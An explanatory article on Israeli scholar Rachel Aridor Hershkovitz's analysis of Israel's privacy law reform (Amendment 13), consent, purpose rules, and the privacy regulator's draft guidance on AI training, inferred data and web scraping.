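# Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz on AI Regulation and Data Protection in Israel

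## Who Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz is and how Israel's privacy law developed

Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz is an Israeli legal scholar and a senior researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), an independent research institute in Jerusalem. She writes on privacy, cybersecurity and technology law. Much of her work concerns Israel's Privacy Protection Law, a 1981 statute that covers intrusions into private life and the processing of personal data. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a major reform of the law, Amendment 13, in August 2024, and it took effect on 14 August 2025. Aridor Hershkovitz (2026) judges in her Hebrew monograph *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel* that the reform widened the law's reach and strengthened its enforcement but left the rules on what organisations may do with personal information largely unchanged. She considers it an incomplete answer to data processing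 in an age of AI and cross-border digital services.

She earned her first law degree and her doctorate at the University of Haifa, and a master's degree at New York University. Her doctorate was on the choice of regulatory tools for cybersecurity, according to *Dr. Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz*, her staff profile at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI). She compared the rules of the United States and England and studied how government and business can cooperate. At IDI she has worked on employee monitoring, surveillance malware, the reuse of medical data, social networks and AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic she was among those who opposed using the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, to trace contacts and enforce quarantine.

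She also took part in the history she describes, attending nearly all of the sessions on Amendment 13 that the Knesset's Constitution, Law and Justice Committee held over about eight months. Israeli law at the time required many organisations to register their databases with the state. On 26 December 2023 she told the committee that an organisation could easily avoid this duty by keeping its databases below the size that triggered registration, and then process information undisturbed. In her monograph, she prefers two other safeguards, an impact assessment (a documented review of a project's risks to privacy) and a privacy officer inside the organisation.

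### From private letters to databases

The government's 1980 bill dealt with one person intruding on another, for instance by going through their letters or using devices to listen in on them and follow them. Prior consent, express or implied, made such an intrusion lawful. The bill did not cover databases. In January 1981 the committee began to worry that the bill ignored computers, and it set up a panel of experts under its chair, David Glass. On the panel's advice, the committee added a second chapter of ten sections. Its members had in mind modest collections of information, such as a political party's notes from a door-to-door survey or the records a doctor updates while examining patients. The chapter required databases to be registered, limited the use of information to the lawful purpose for which the database existed, and let people inspect and correct their own records.

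The statute therefore combines two subjects that most countries put in separate laws. Chapter A protects what lawyers call classical privacy, the "right to be let alone" that Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended in 1890, and Chapter B protects data. Amendment 13 kept them together. Aridor Hershkovitz traces much of today's uncertainty to this, because lawyers still have to judge digital processing partly by a list of intrusions written for an earlier era.

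The Knesset made two important amendments in the following decades. In 1996, as leaks from databases multiplied, it extended the registration rules, defined sensitive information and imposed a duty of data security. In 2007 it required consent to be informed, which means people must receive the information they reasonably need to decide, in a form they can understand. That amendment also let courts award damages for an invasion of privacy without proof of harm.

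The regulator developed outside the statute, starting with a 2006 government decision that created a law and technology authority within the Ministry of Justice. The authority's head became the registrar of databases. It was renamed the Privacy Protection Authority in 2017. In October 2022 the government recognised its independence in using its powers, though it remained part of the ministry. Security regulations in force since 2018 base an organisation's duties on the size of its database, the sensitivity of the contents and the number of people with access. The regulations significantly changed how organisations had to protect information but, as Aridor Hershkovitz points out, did not settle what organisations could do with it.

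Between 2007 and 2024 the Knesset passed no substantial amendment to the privacy law. Members proposed bills on employers who track their staff, reporting data breaches, the right to be forgotten and children's privacy, but none became law. The government's narrow 2011 bill would have strengthened the regulator's powers of inspection and enforcement, as a committee had recommended in 2007. It passed its first reading in November 2011 and then received only one committee hearing, in June 2012, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Review of the Israeli Protection of Privacy Bill Amendment 14 2021* (2021).

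Most of the later arguments came up at that hearing. The head of the regulator, Yoram Hacohen, said he had to confront powerful public and private bodies using archaic rules from 1981. The committee's chair, David Rotem, wanted all the planned amendments together in one code, and complained that the ministry had made an art of dragging out legislation for years. Aridor Hershkovitz calls his complaint a prophecy that seems to have fulfilled itself. The Knesset dissolved that October. In 2018 the government reintroduced much the same bill with a new chapter on security agencies, but the Knesset dissolved again before the committee could discuss it.

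In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows personal data to be processed only on a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract. The GDPR also gives people rights to have their data erased or transferred, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, requires impact assessments and privacy officers in certain cases, and allows national authorities to impose heavy fines. According to Aridor Hershkovitz, Israel's statute still suited the technology of 2007, the year the first iPhone was released.

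### What Amendment 13 changed

The bill that finally succeeded dates from January 2022. It joined the enforcement powers of the 2018 bill to a ministry draft of 2020 on definitions and registration. The government had numbered it 14, and the Knesset adopted it as Amendment 13 on 5 August 2024, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Privacy Protection Bill (Amendment No. 13, formerly No. 14)* records. Aridor Hershkovitz describes the original as rather thin, and much of the final content came from the committee. The main changes, which the Library of Congress' *Israel*, a legal notice of November 2025, also summarises, are these:

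- Personal information now means any data about a person who is identified or can be identified with reasonable effort. The old law had a closed list of types, such as health, finances and beliefs. The amendment also widened other key definitions.
- Registration now applies only to public bodies and to data traders, whose main purpose is to collect information and pass it on, if they hold data on more than 10,000 people. A separate duty to notify the regulator covers unregistered databases with specially sensitive information on large numbers of people, from a threshold of 100,000.
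- Public bodies, those who process data for them, and data traders above the same threshold must appoint a privacy officer. So must organisations whose main business involves systematic monitoring of people, or specially sensitive information, on a considerable scale. Security agencies are exempt.
- The regulator can impose administrative fines, and the statute itself now establishes its position and functions.
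- Courts can award up to 10,000 shekels (about $3,000) without proof of harm for breaches that the law lists.
- The two-year limit on privacy lawsuits is gone. The general limitation period, usually seven years, replaces it, but only for claims that arose after 14 August 2025.

The Library of Congress describes the result as bringing Israel's protections into line with European standards. Aridor Hershkovitz is more cautious, and the list supports her on at least one point. Almost every item concerns who falls under the law and what happens to those who break it, and the list lacks a general set of lawful bases for processing personal data, which is the centre of the European system.

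### What the drafters wanted

The Ministry of Justice insisted on a partial reform, with the substantive rules to follow in a later bill. The Privacy Protection Authority mainly wanted enforcement powers quickly, so that it could do its job even under a deficient law. The committee wanted to bring Israeli law as close as possible to the European model without placing unmanageable burdens on small and medium-sized businesses. It also feared that the regulator would have too much discretion over private firms and would be too weak against government departments, since it sits inside one itself.

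"The committee" in this account often means its chair, Simcha Rothman. Aridor Hershkovitz's footnotes repeatedly cite him for the committee's views, and the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 347 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2024), the minutes of the 18 June 2024 session, list no other committee member as present.

Database registration was one of the more sharply disputed issues. The regulator argued that without registration it would struggle to find the databases that needed a closer look, although its head had told the committee in 2012 that the law should move away from such formal duties. The Israel Democracy Institute's *הצעת חוק הגנת הפרטיות (תיקון 14), התשפ"ב–2022* (2023), a submission to the committee on the bill, called registration a dead letter and asked for its abolition. It noted that the regulator itself had said it did not enforce the duty and checked compliance only when it was already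 investigating something else. The institute also gave the example of a start-up that studies its users' shopping habits. Under the bill, such a company might not learn whether the regulator would approve its database until it had built the product and gathered data on 500,000 people.

The committee accepted much of this for private firms but kept the duty for public bodies, because the state collects information by compulsion and citizens should know what it holds. The regulator won the separate duty of notification. It had also wanted each notice to state how the organisation had obtained consent or what other authority it had for the processing. The committee removed this requirement, reasoning that firms would have needed a lawyer's opinion to answer and that the regulator could always ask in a particular case.

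Small businesses came up repeatedly, usually through the example of a neighbourhood grocer who keeps a list of customers' names and email addresses. The government's bill would have covered even that list. Officials warned that contact details alone can reveal a lot and are often used for phishing, or sending fake messages to steal information. The committee still exempted many simple contact lists, partly to give grocers a reason not to collect anything more. It also feared that a law covering everything would become ineffective in practice.

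The ministry gave way on privacy officers. The government's bill did not mention them, and the ministry wanted to leave them for the later bill. The committee refused to wait, and Rothman worried that Israel would become a backyard for privacy violations. Officials then held a series of online meetings with academics, practising lawyers and civil society groups, and Aridor Hershkovitz took part. The ministry and the regulator at first thought the new officer should replace the existing security officer, but the participants persuaded them to keep both. She regards the meetings as a model for drafting regulation. The next dispute was over who should need an officer. The regulator preferred fixed criteria, which are easy to enforce, while lawyers and civil society groups wanted tests of actual risk like those in the GDPR. The final text combines the two.

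The hardest question was how much power to give a regulator when the law is unclear about what is forbidden. The regulator asked for authority to order the registration of otherwise exempt databases, which its legal adviser said would let it give their owners instructions without opening enforcement proceedings. The committee refused. Aridor Hershkovitz thinks it was right, because the owners would have faced what amounted to enforcement, without clear rules or transparency. But she also sees the request as a sign of the regulator's difficulty, because it had to find some way to give organisations instructions that the statute lacked. The committee added procedural checks instead. Organisations can ask for an advance opinion on whether a database complies with the law, and the regulator must apply to a court for an order to stop processing or delete a database to halt serious breaches. Going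 to court also keeps disputes with public bodies from being left to the government's internal procedures.

### The second bill

The ministry had said in its 2020 draft that it was postponing lawful bases, new rights for individuals and duties of accountability because they were highly complex and required a delicate balance between competing rights and interests. It did not want them to hold up other bills that were urgent and ready. It promised a further draft on these subjects "in the coming months".

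Reform in stages has some merit, since the bills of 2011 and 2018 both lapsed when the Knesset dissolved, and a fuller code would probably have needed even more time. But the case for it depends on the second stage arriving. In the committee, officials called the coming bill "Amendment 15". Dvash (2024) reported in *Overview of Amendment No. 13 to the Israeli Privacy Law* that, according to the ministry, drafting was well advanced. When Aridor Hershkovitz finished her monograph, published in March 2026, the ministry had still not released a comprehensive draft to the public. She therefore objects not only to the pace of reform but also to the regulator already having its new powers while the organisations subject to them have no date for the rules that would define what is lawful.

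### Which texts are hers

Aridor Hershkovitz is the sole author of the monograph on Amendment 13 and of a 2025 IDI study on the privacy of remote workers. The monograph carries the institute's usual notice that it does not necessarily reflect IDI's position. She and Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, who heads the institute's programme on democracy in the information age, wrote a draft law, Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler (2019), *Privacy Protection Bill*, and a study of voter privacy, Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler (2026), *The Algorithmic Campaign*. They also answered the ministry's call for comments on reforming the law in December 2020. The November 2023 submission is written as "we" on behalf of IDI, so its arguments are the institute's, even where she makes similar ones under her own name.

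## What the law covers and when personal information may be used

Aridor Hershkovitz's main objection to Amendment 13 is that it widened the law's reach and gave the regulator power to impose fines, but did not settle which uses of data are lawful. As a result, Aridor Hershkovitz expects that organisations will struggle to know what they may do, that the regulator will find the law hard to enforce, and that people may end up with weaker protection in practice.

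Dvash independently supports her claim about the missing rules, finding that the amendment left out new lawful bases and wider rights for individuals. These omissions affect how the law treats sensitive information. The amendment lengthened the list of specially sensitive information, which now ranges from genetic data to payroll details. Under the GDPR, as Dvash notes, such a label restricts what an organisation may do with the data. In Israel it mainly affects notification and security duties, the need for a privacy officer and the size of a fine. The Israel Democracy Institute made much the same point to the Knesset committee in December 2023, a week after telling it that the amendment must come together with reform of the substantive law.

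The amendment did make some changes. It took a rule about the purpose of using information, which had applied only to databases subject to registration, and extended it to all databases. It also banned processing information without permission from the body in charge of the database, and processing unlawfully collected information. But this last ban helps only if people know what collection is unlawful, and the Ministry of Justice told the committee that the amendment added no new prohibitions. Rothman, the committee's chair, complained that in data processing "nobody knows what is permitted and what is forbidden".

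Aridor Hershkovitz's monograph appeared about seven months after the amendment took effect, so the harm she describes is still a prediction. She wants the Knesset to judge the amendment's effects from the regulator's annual reports. The committee also reduced the risk of surprise fines. If the regulator thinks an organisation is using unlawfully collected information, it must first hear the organisation and order it to stop. The organisation can appeal to a magistrates' court, and it can be fined only if it disobeys an order that remains in force.

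### Three gates to the law

Aridor Hershkovitz describes the law's scope as a journey through three gates. The law's data duties apply to an organisation only if it handles personal information, keeps it in a database and fills a role the law defines.

The old definition of personal information was a closed list, which Aridor Hershkovitz calls a kind of grocery list. It included "personality", "personal status", opinions and beliefs. The new definition depends on whether someone can be "identified with reasonable effort, directly or indirectly", in Dvash's translation. The statute's examples, which are not exhaustive, include location data, an online identifier and a fact about a person's health or social situation.

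The definition does not specify what effort is reasonable, so Aridor Hershkovitz turns to the GDPR's preamble and European guidance. Their test covers every means that the organisation or anyone else would reasonably use to identify a person, given the cost, the time, and the technology available now or likely to appear while the organisation still holds the data. Storage is a form of processing, so a company that plans to keep records for ten years has to consider how easily someone could identify people from them by the end of that period.

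The purpose of the processing also matters, because data that an organisation collects in order to identify people is personal information even before it has identified them. In an example she takes from European regulators, a transport company keeps a database of graffiti on its vehicles, including each artist's tag. The tags don't name anyone, but the company keeps the records in the hope of eventually finding the culprits, so it must treat them as personal information from the start.

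Dvash considers the European definition stricter than the Israeli one because the European definition does not mention reasonableness. Aridor Hershkovitz treats the two tests as close because the GDPR's preamble does mention it. Her account of the GDPR is fuller. However, the Israeli definition lists none of the European factors, and the regulator and the courts will have to decide whether to adopt them.

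Aridor Hershkovitz reads the law as not covering anonymised data if nobody could re-identify the person with reasonable effort. The committee discussed the question but did not settle it. The regulator defines anonymisation as altering data to "reduce or prevent" identification, and merely reducing the risk would be a weak standard. She argues that the regulator's definition has to be read together with the new definition of personal information.

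Whether a record counts as personal also depends on whose means of re-identifying people are considered. A 2018 Ministry of Health circular on the reuse of medical data considers only means available to the general public, while the GDPR also counts tools that only some organisations have. Aridor Hershkovitz thinks the narrower test might answer critics who fear that every anonymised record would otherwise count as personal. It would also leave patients exposed to anyone with better tools than the public has. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler had warned in the summary of their 2019 draft law that techniques for re-identifying people were improving.

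Aridor Hershkovitz would remove the database requirement. She calls the database a fiction because organisations hold data in many systems, combine it in different ways as their needs change, and call some of it a database only because the statute requires one. Personal information outside a database gets less protection, and because some fines depend on a database's size, a company might divide its data to lower a possible fine. The GDPR has no such requirement for automated processing. To show how badly the concept fits office work, Dvash describes a civil servant who lists the participants of an awareness day in a spreadsheet. This creates a database, so the public body must apply to register it and may have to wait up to 60 days before using the list.

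The law exempts simple contact lists by excluding them from its definition of a database. A list qualifies if it contains only names, addresses and contact details, covers no more than 100,000 people and reveals nothing else about them. The owner must also hold no other collection with further details about the same people. Few businesses will meet that last condition, because most keep orders, invoices or receipts. A business whose list is exempt has no duty under the privacy law to secure it.

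Aridor Hershkovitz considers a threshold of 100,000 too high for an exemption meant to help small shops, especially as cyberattacks on Israel have increased since October 2023. She cites a scam in the summer of 2025 in which customers of the travel site Booking lost thousands of shekels after receiving convincing messages asking them to re-enter their card details. The scam shows how costly fake messages can be, but it is weak evidence about exempt lists because Booking also holds reservations and so would not qualify for the exemption. She suggests a lower threshold, or a security duty that applies even to exempt lists.

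The last condition concerns roles. A controller is whoever sets the purposes of the processing, alone or with others. A holder is an outside body that processes the information for the controller. When a law firm sends salary data to a payroll company, the firm is the controller and the payroll company is the holder. European law defines a controller by its power over both purposes and means. The EU's highest court interpreted this definition broadly in 2018, holding that people who run a Facebook fan page share responsibility with Facebook for personal data they never see. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2021, the controller must also decide the essential means, such as which data to process, for how long and who gets access.

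Israeli officials insisted on defining the controller as whoever sets the purposes of processing, regardless of who chooses the methods, partly so that a controller could not shift the blame to a contractor. Aridor Hershkovitz worries that the regulator may pursue bodies with no real control over the data, though she presents this as something to monitor. She more firmly criticizes the law for not specifying whether the controller or the holder must comply with the rule on purpose and the duty to notify people.

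### What consent does in Israeli law

Section 1 of the law forbids anyone to "infringe the privacy of another without his consent", and section 2 lists the infringements. Most are classic intrusions, such as tailing someone or photographing them in private. A broader item covers using knowledge of a person's "private affairs", or passing it on, for a purpose other than the one it was given for.

Much depends on how widely one reads the phrase "private affairs". The leading case, Ventura, concerned a database of bounced cheques and unpaid debts. The court held that private affairs include a person's name, address, telephone number and workplace. Rothman argued in committee that the phrase should be read much more narrowly now that the law has its own broad definition of personal information. The regulator could adopt the wider reading and use its new fines to stop many kinds of processing.

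The dispute matters because organisations need consent only for processing that infringes privacy. Processing outside the list needs neither consent nor any other lawful basis. Aridor Hershkovitz thinks few cases fall outside it, but the boundary is hard to find. She gives the example of an employee who installs apps on a work phone, and the apps track his shopping habits to show him advertisements. A labour court judge's passing remark in 2017 prompted the question of whether this makes the phone partly public, so that his employer may track him through it without asking.

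In her more careful statements, Aridor Hershkovitz says that consent is the only lawful basis the privacy law itself provides for processing that infringes privacy. This seriously limits private companies that have no special authority from another statute. At times she writes that consent is the only condition for lawful processing, which is too strong, because other statutes can authorise processing and the privacy law has its own defences, such as good faith.

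### Why she thinks consent protects people poorly

When people consent to the use of their personal information, they often disclose information about others too. A driver who reports an accident to an insurer also gives details of the other drivers and the witnesses. Someone who joins a social network may share their whole contact list, and a genetic test reveals information about relatives. Asking the customer for permission does not protect these other people, and the organisation may have no practical way to ask them.

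Amendment 13 requires an organisation that asks people for information to tell them what will happen if they do not agree. This is useful in a clinic, where a patient can learn that she can still have a blood test if she refuses to share data for research. An employer must give the same notice, even though the law gives little weight to an employee's consent because the imbalance of power may leave the employee unable to refuse. Aridor Hershkovitz calls this result absurd and says it would not arise if the law gave employers another basis for the processing they need.

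Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler argued in 2019 that people also consent out of habit, because daily life online requires it, and come to treat consent as worthless. They added that ignoring the terms of service may be rational, since a user may expect no harm or assume that someone else will bring a class action if something goes wrong. Even a careful reader cannot foresee every use of their information. For example, parents who accept cameras in a preschool for safety may not imagine software that ranks their children by ability.

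Companies that cannot get consent may turn to the law's defences, which the Knesset did not design for routine processing. Rothman gave the committee a hypothetical case in which a grocer stores customers' purchases on Google's cloud. Google infers from one man's regular purchases of plasters that he has a clotting disorder, then shows him advertisements for treatment. Google could argue that the infringement happened in the ordinary course of its business and that it published nothing. Lawyers in the committee also said the law could discourage companies from checking in advance whether a new use is allowed, because a company that checks may find it harder to plead good faith later.

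### Other grounds and the right to withdraw

Her solution is to add lawful bases on the European model and a right to withdraw consent at any time. Customers could then end any processing that relies on their consent, which would make consent the least dependable basis for a company. The company would therefore look for another basis first, and would have to justify the use itself instead of pointing to a box that the customer ticked. A shop that needs an address to deliver a parcel could rely on the contract of sale, but it would need a separate justification for selling the address to an advertiser.

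Some of the new legal bases would also be vague. The GDPR lets organisations process data for their legitimate interests unless people's rights outweigh them, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about that balance. The reform would give organisations a clearer framework for their decisions but would not remove the uncertainty she complains of.

It would also let companies process some data without asking, and defenders of consent are likely to object to this. Aridor Hershkovitz refers readers to Michael Birnhack's article *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* for the opposing view. Tel Aviv University's *אני מסכים!* (2025), an invitation to a roundtable on consent, describes consent as a basic principle that applies across all areas of privacy. On the control view, each person decides who may have information about them, how much and when. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz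 Altshuler accept that this idea is central to the GDPR and underlies the rights it gives individuals. They object only to treating it as the sole foundation of privacy, because they think people's control over their data is largely imaginary.

Yet several of the rights she wants to add would give people more control. The disagreement seems to be about when people should exercise it. Clicking to agree before the processing starts gives them little control, but they may have more if they can stop it once they see the effects. For processing based on a company's own interests, she proposes a right to object on grounds such as health or financial hardship. The company would have to show that it had weighed its interests against the person's privacy. This answers part of the criticism, but individuals would still have to notice the processing and complain about it.

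### The regulator's paper on consent

In February 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority published a draft paper to clarify the existing rule on consent. According to law.co.il's *Israeli Privacy Authority Clarifies Consent Under Privacy Law* (2025), the draft treated the notice required by the statute as a minimum. Organisations would have to add further details where relevant and be able to prove that people had understood enough to agree, especially if the organisation relied on implied consent.

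Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler replied in March with the Israel Democracy Institute's opinion, *גילוי דעת של הרשות להגנת הפרטיות בנושא הסכמה בדיני הגנת הפרטיות* (2025). They praised the draft as serious and thorough, and welcomed the regulator's openness about how it would interpret the law. Aridor Hershkovitz later cites the opinion in her monograph to support her argument that a law centred on consent pushes companies towards the defences.

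The regulator published the final version of its guidance on consent on 25 February 2026. Gornitzky's *Israeli Privacy Protection Authority Publishes New Guidance on Obtaining Consent* (2026) reports that it will guide supervision and enforcement. The guidance deals with how to obtain consent but expressly leaves aside when an organisation needs it, according to the passages that the lawyer Eyal Sagi (2026) quotes in *גילוי דעת בנושא הסכמה בדיני הגנת הפרטיות*. Companies therefore still have to work out for themselves whether they need consent.

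### Using information for a new purpose

Israeli law also limits the use of personal information to its original purpose, a rule known as purpose adherence. Under Amendment 13, personal information in a database may be processed only for the purpose lawfully set for that database. The older rule on private affairs refers to the purpose for which someone supplied the information, and the duty of notice refers to the purpose for which the organisation requested it. Lawyers told the committee that the relation between the three was unclear. Aridor Hershkovitz had suggested tying the rule to the document in which organisations must already describe their databases, and the final wording does so.

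The GDPR's purpose limitation rule is more flexible because it also allows later uses that are compatible with the original purpose. To decide whether a new use is compatible, an organisation considers how closely the purposes are connected, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use would affect the people concerned.

She illustrates the difference with an app that finds suitable routes on public transport and collects the user's age, mobility, impatience, sensitivity to heat and anxiety about the environment. The operator wants to use this information to advertise a fast taxi service. Purpose adherence forbids this, while purpose limitation might allow it after the operator has weighed the factors. In her other example, researchers studying treatments for Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, find patterns that might help doctors detect colon cancer early. Under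 the Israeli rule they cannot use the data to follow up the discovery, whereas the GDPR makes special allowance for research.

The Crohn's case is a stronger argument for reform than the travel app, because patients stand to gain and the researchers could not have known what they would find. Some of the app's users would be glad that the law stops a company from using details of their anxiety and limited mobility for advertising, and the European test could well lead to the same result once the operator considers how sensitive those details are.

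She also argues that the strict rule will be easy to avoid. Controllers can write long, vague lists of purposes at the start. If they did not collect the information by consent or under a statute, they can also set up a new database whenever they think of a new use. The requirement that a purpose be "lawfully" set should limit the vaguest lists, because the drafters meant that the purpose must be specific and explicit. It does less to stop a company from creating another database, since that is easy to do.

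### The 2019 draft bill

Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler had already drafted a law that dealt with most of these problems. It came out of an expert group they convened in 2016 with the lawyer Haim Ravia, and they meant it to replace the 1981 statute entirely. The draft would have abolished database registration, and it defined personal information in nearly the same words Amendment 13 adopted five years later.

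Under the draft, processing that broke the law's provisions infringed privacy even if the person had agreed to it. The draft listed several legitimate grounds for processing, with consent last in both order and importance. Consent had to be free as well as informed, and people had an absolute right to withdraw it. A separate clause allowed organisations to use information for a purpose similar to the original one.

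The two say they hesitated for a long time before keeping classical privacy and data protection in a single statute. They wanted to keep a structure familiar to lawyers and businesses, and they feared that two bills would take longer to pass. This qualifies her later criticism of the law's two-part structure. A combined statute can work if the part on data has its own rules about lawful use.

In 2022 Gilad Kariv, a member of the Knesset, based a private bill mainly on the draft, but the bill did not pass. Aridor Hershkovitz says the draft also helped in some of the committee's debates on Amendment 13 by clarifying what needed to change. The Knesset has not yet adopted the draft's list of lawful grounds or its clause on similar purposes.

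## How the privacy law applies to AI systems

Israel's privacy law has no chapter on AI, so the gaps in its general rules also affect companies that train and use AI models. A developer may hold data on millions of people, have no contact with most of them and have only a rough idea of what the finished model will do. The developer usually needs these people's consent if the processing infringes their privacy, and it must set the purposes of its database in advance.

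In draft guidance dated 28 April 2025, the Privacy Protection Authority tried to explain how these rules apply to AI. It intended to follow this interpretation when supervising organisations, investigating them and imposing fines under Amendment 13. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler signed the Israel Democracy Institute's (2025) response on 3 August, eleven days before the amendment took effect. They agreed that AI needs regulation but objected that the Authority was trying to change the law without the Knesset. In March 2026 Aridor Hershkovitz still cited the guidance as a draft for public comment.

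The two also wanted a fuller account of the regulator's authority and of how other countries handle the same questions. The complaint about authority is stronger, because the regulator refers only generally to its powers under the law, whereas its footnotes do cite European, French, British and Canadian guidance and the OECD's recommendations on AI.

### Training, models and inferred information

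The regulator adapts the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under the draft, the privacy law applies whenever a model stores or processes personal information, in training or in use, deliberately or by mistake. This can include a trained model, which can retain some of its training data. The regulator cites its French counterpart, which found that certain algorithms may contain fragments of the data by design and that others may keep personal data by accident. It also warns of attacks that extract this data, and wants organisations to monitor for them.

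Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler want the regulator to distinguish between the training process, the trained model and the finished system that people use. A model is a mathematical representation of patterns in data and does not necessarily contain a record of anyone. The finished system adds an interface and receives new data, which may or may not be personal. Because the law's data duties cover only personal information in a database, the two call the regulator's statement about models legally desirable but inaccurate. They add that a model might fall under the exemption for simple contact lists, though few developers train models only on names and addresses.

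Their objection is more persuasive for a model that has kept only general patterns than for one that can reproduce someone's home address on request. A person whose address can be reproduced needs as much protection as someone listed in a spreadsheet. The obstacle to protecting that person is the database requirement, which Aridor Hershkovitz wants to abolish.

They also dispute the regulator's position on inferred information. The draft quotes the legal scholar Michael Birnhack, who explains that a system finds patterns in many people's data, then compares one person's details with those patterns to classify the person or predict what they will do. The result may be something the person never disclosed. The regulator writes that there is "no dispute" that the law covers personal information created this way. They disagree in the Israel Democracy Institute response, because not every inference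 concerns an identifiable person.

That is true, but the regulator's claim is narrower. It covers only personal information, and the regulator bases it on a government team's report about AI in finance, which discusses inferences about a specific person. That description includes a prediction that a named customer will default on a loan, but not a forecast of how much stock a shop will need.

Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler also ask the regulator to distinguish between kinds of use, including recommendation systems, ranking tools and systems that control access to critical public services. They separate software that advises a person from software that acts alone. Without a scale of risk, they argue, a tool that predicts stock levels could face the same demands as one that decides which hospital patients get priority.

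The regulator singles out high-risk uses and considers the sensitivity and amount of data, the type of organisation and whether the data concern groups such as children. But a developer cannot tell from the draft which level of risk applies or what each level requires. The regulator expects a medium or high level of security for many AI systems' databases, depending on their contents, and says it will consider requiring the high level for certain others. Aridor Hershkovitz and her co-author are less accurate when they say it assumes that every AI system needs the highest level.

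### What people must know before they agree

Under the draft, an organisation that relies on consent for an AI system must explain how the system works in enough detail for people to decide. It must tell them what kinds of information the system may use and where that information comes from. It must also describe each purpose, including training, and the risks, to privacy or otherwise. People should know they are dealing with a bot when this could materially affect their decision.

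Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler objected that the statute's duty of notice, which the Knesset had just amended, requires none of these details. They also found it odd that the regulator relied on its own 2022 position paper and a draft paper on consent. The regulator has since finalised the consent paper, but it is still unclear whether it has the authority to require these details. Its best argument is that the statute requires consent to be informed. This supports a duty to explain risks when a company relies on consent, but less so when an organisation collects data under another statute.

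The regulator also wants a clearer explanation and more explicit consent for complex or unexpected uses, including those that go beyond the main reason people dealt with the organisation. The Israel Democracy Institute response argues that purpose adherence takes no account of a "main purpose" or of reasonable expectations.

The two are right about the statute, but the regulator can ask for clearer consent to a surprising purpose without permitting purposes the company never listed. They also describe a separate opt-in as mandatory, while the regulator gives it as an example.

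The law's defences are another point of disagreement. The regulator says organisations using AI in ways that pose a high risk to privacy will face a heavier burden if they later plead good faith or public interest. It bases this on a statutory presumption against anyone who knowingly infringes privacy more than was reasonably necessary. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler fear that companies will mistake these defences for permission because the regulator discusses them alongside lawful bases, although a defence helps only after someone has brought a case. Their concern is reasonable, since elsewhere in the draft the regulator refers to processing "that relies on" the defences.

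### Scraping public pages

Developers often collect training data by scraping (using software to copy information from websites). Several of the privacy law's rules fit this practice awkwardly because they assume that someone supplied the information. When the Knesset committee asked about scraping, an official from the regulator said it depended on the websites and their terms of use. According to Aridor Hershkovitz, the official accepted that the purpose rule then under discussion would not cover someone who stood in a town square and compiled a database of passers-by.

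The committee also discussed the tax authority, which searches social networks for undeclared businesses. For example, it might find a customer's post recommending a beautician who works from home and doesn't know about the post. Amendment 13 protects a controller that could not have known that the data it received came from an unlawful source. The committee worried that this would not help a controller that scrapes data, because nobody gives it the data, and tried to fix this by clarifying who counts as the supplier.

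In the draft, the regulator treats scraping personal information for AI as an unlawful infringement of privacy unless the person has given informed consent. Posting something publicly can count as consent to scraping for other general purposes, but only if the site's terms do not reserve the information for a specific purpose, even by implication, and the user has not restricted who can see it. Someone who joins a dating site, for instance, agrees only to uses connected with dating, even if the terms do not prohibit other uses.

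Even if a post meets both conditions, the regulator says it will generally not count as consent to train a system whose uses and risks are very uncertain, such as a general-purpose model. It also does not count as consent to train especially risky systems, so a company could not use names and photographs from a social network to train facial recognition. The case for consent is even weaker if the information was posted by someone other than the person it is about.

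The Israel Democracy Institute response describes this as abolishing implied consent. The regulator's wording is more qualified and leaves room for some uses of public posts. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot ask millions of people individually for consent, so in practice the result for developers is close to what Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler fear. They warn that developers may leave out Israeli data, making their models less accurate about Israelis or even biased against them, and that the rule could paralyse AI innovation in Israel. They give no figures for either effect. They also say that the Knesset committee discussed scraping several times and never agreed to the regulator's interpretation.

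The regulator reasons that people who post about themselves cannot be expected to anticipate such uses without an explanation. The two accept that expectations matter, and suggest that the guidance give examples of how to assess what someone who posts publicly would expect. But they point out that this would not solve the conflict with purpose adherence.

The regulator also expects websites where people share personal information to take adequate measures against unlawful scraping. It derives this duty from security regulations that limit access to authorised users and require protection for systems connected to the internet. If someone unlawfully scrapes a site's database, the site must immediately report it as a severe security incident.

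Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler call the duty vague and perhaps unworkable, and say it could strengthen social networks' exclusive control over their users' data. The regulator refers sites to an October 2024 joint statement by privacy authorities that lists suitable measures. The list helps sites block scrapers, but they still have to work out which scraping is unlawful.

### The rights she would add

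Many people never learn that a company has their data. The statute requires notice only when an organisation asks someone for information, so a company that scrapes a person's profile or buys it from a third party generally does not have to notify them. Aridor Hershkovitz would require the controller to notify people in both cases. She would allow narrow exceptions modelled on Article 14 of the GDPR, which exempts cases where notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Scrapers may often invoke that exception, since a public profile need not include contact details. She accepts a limited exemption for security agencies but rejects a general one for public bodies, which had argued that most of them could not comply. She also wants notices to be short, and wants the Knesset to reconsider which of the regulator's extra details they should include.

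Once people know about the processing, they could use the right to object that Aridor Hershkovitz proposes. She adapts it from Article 21 of the GDPR but would limit it to processing based on the substantial interests of the controller or a third party. Israeli law does not yet recognise such interests as a lawful basis for processing, so this right depends on a wider reform.

She also proposes a right to an explanation of automated decisions, drawing on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Lawyers have disputed whether the article prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them. Aridor Hershkovitz follows the prevailing view that it prohibits them. This reading gives employees more protection, because they may not feel free to object when an employer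 uses software to manage them.

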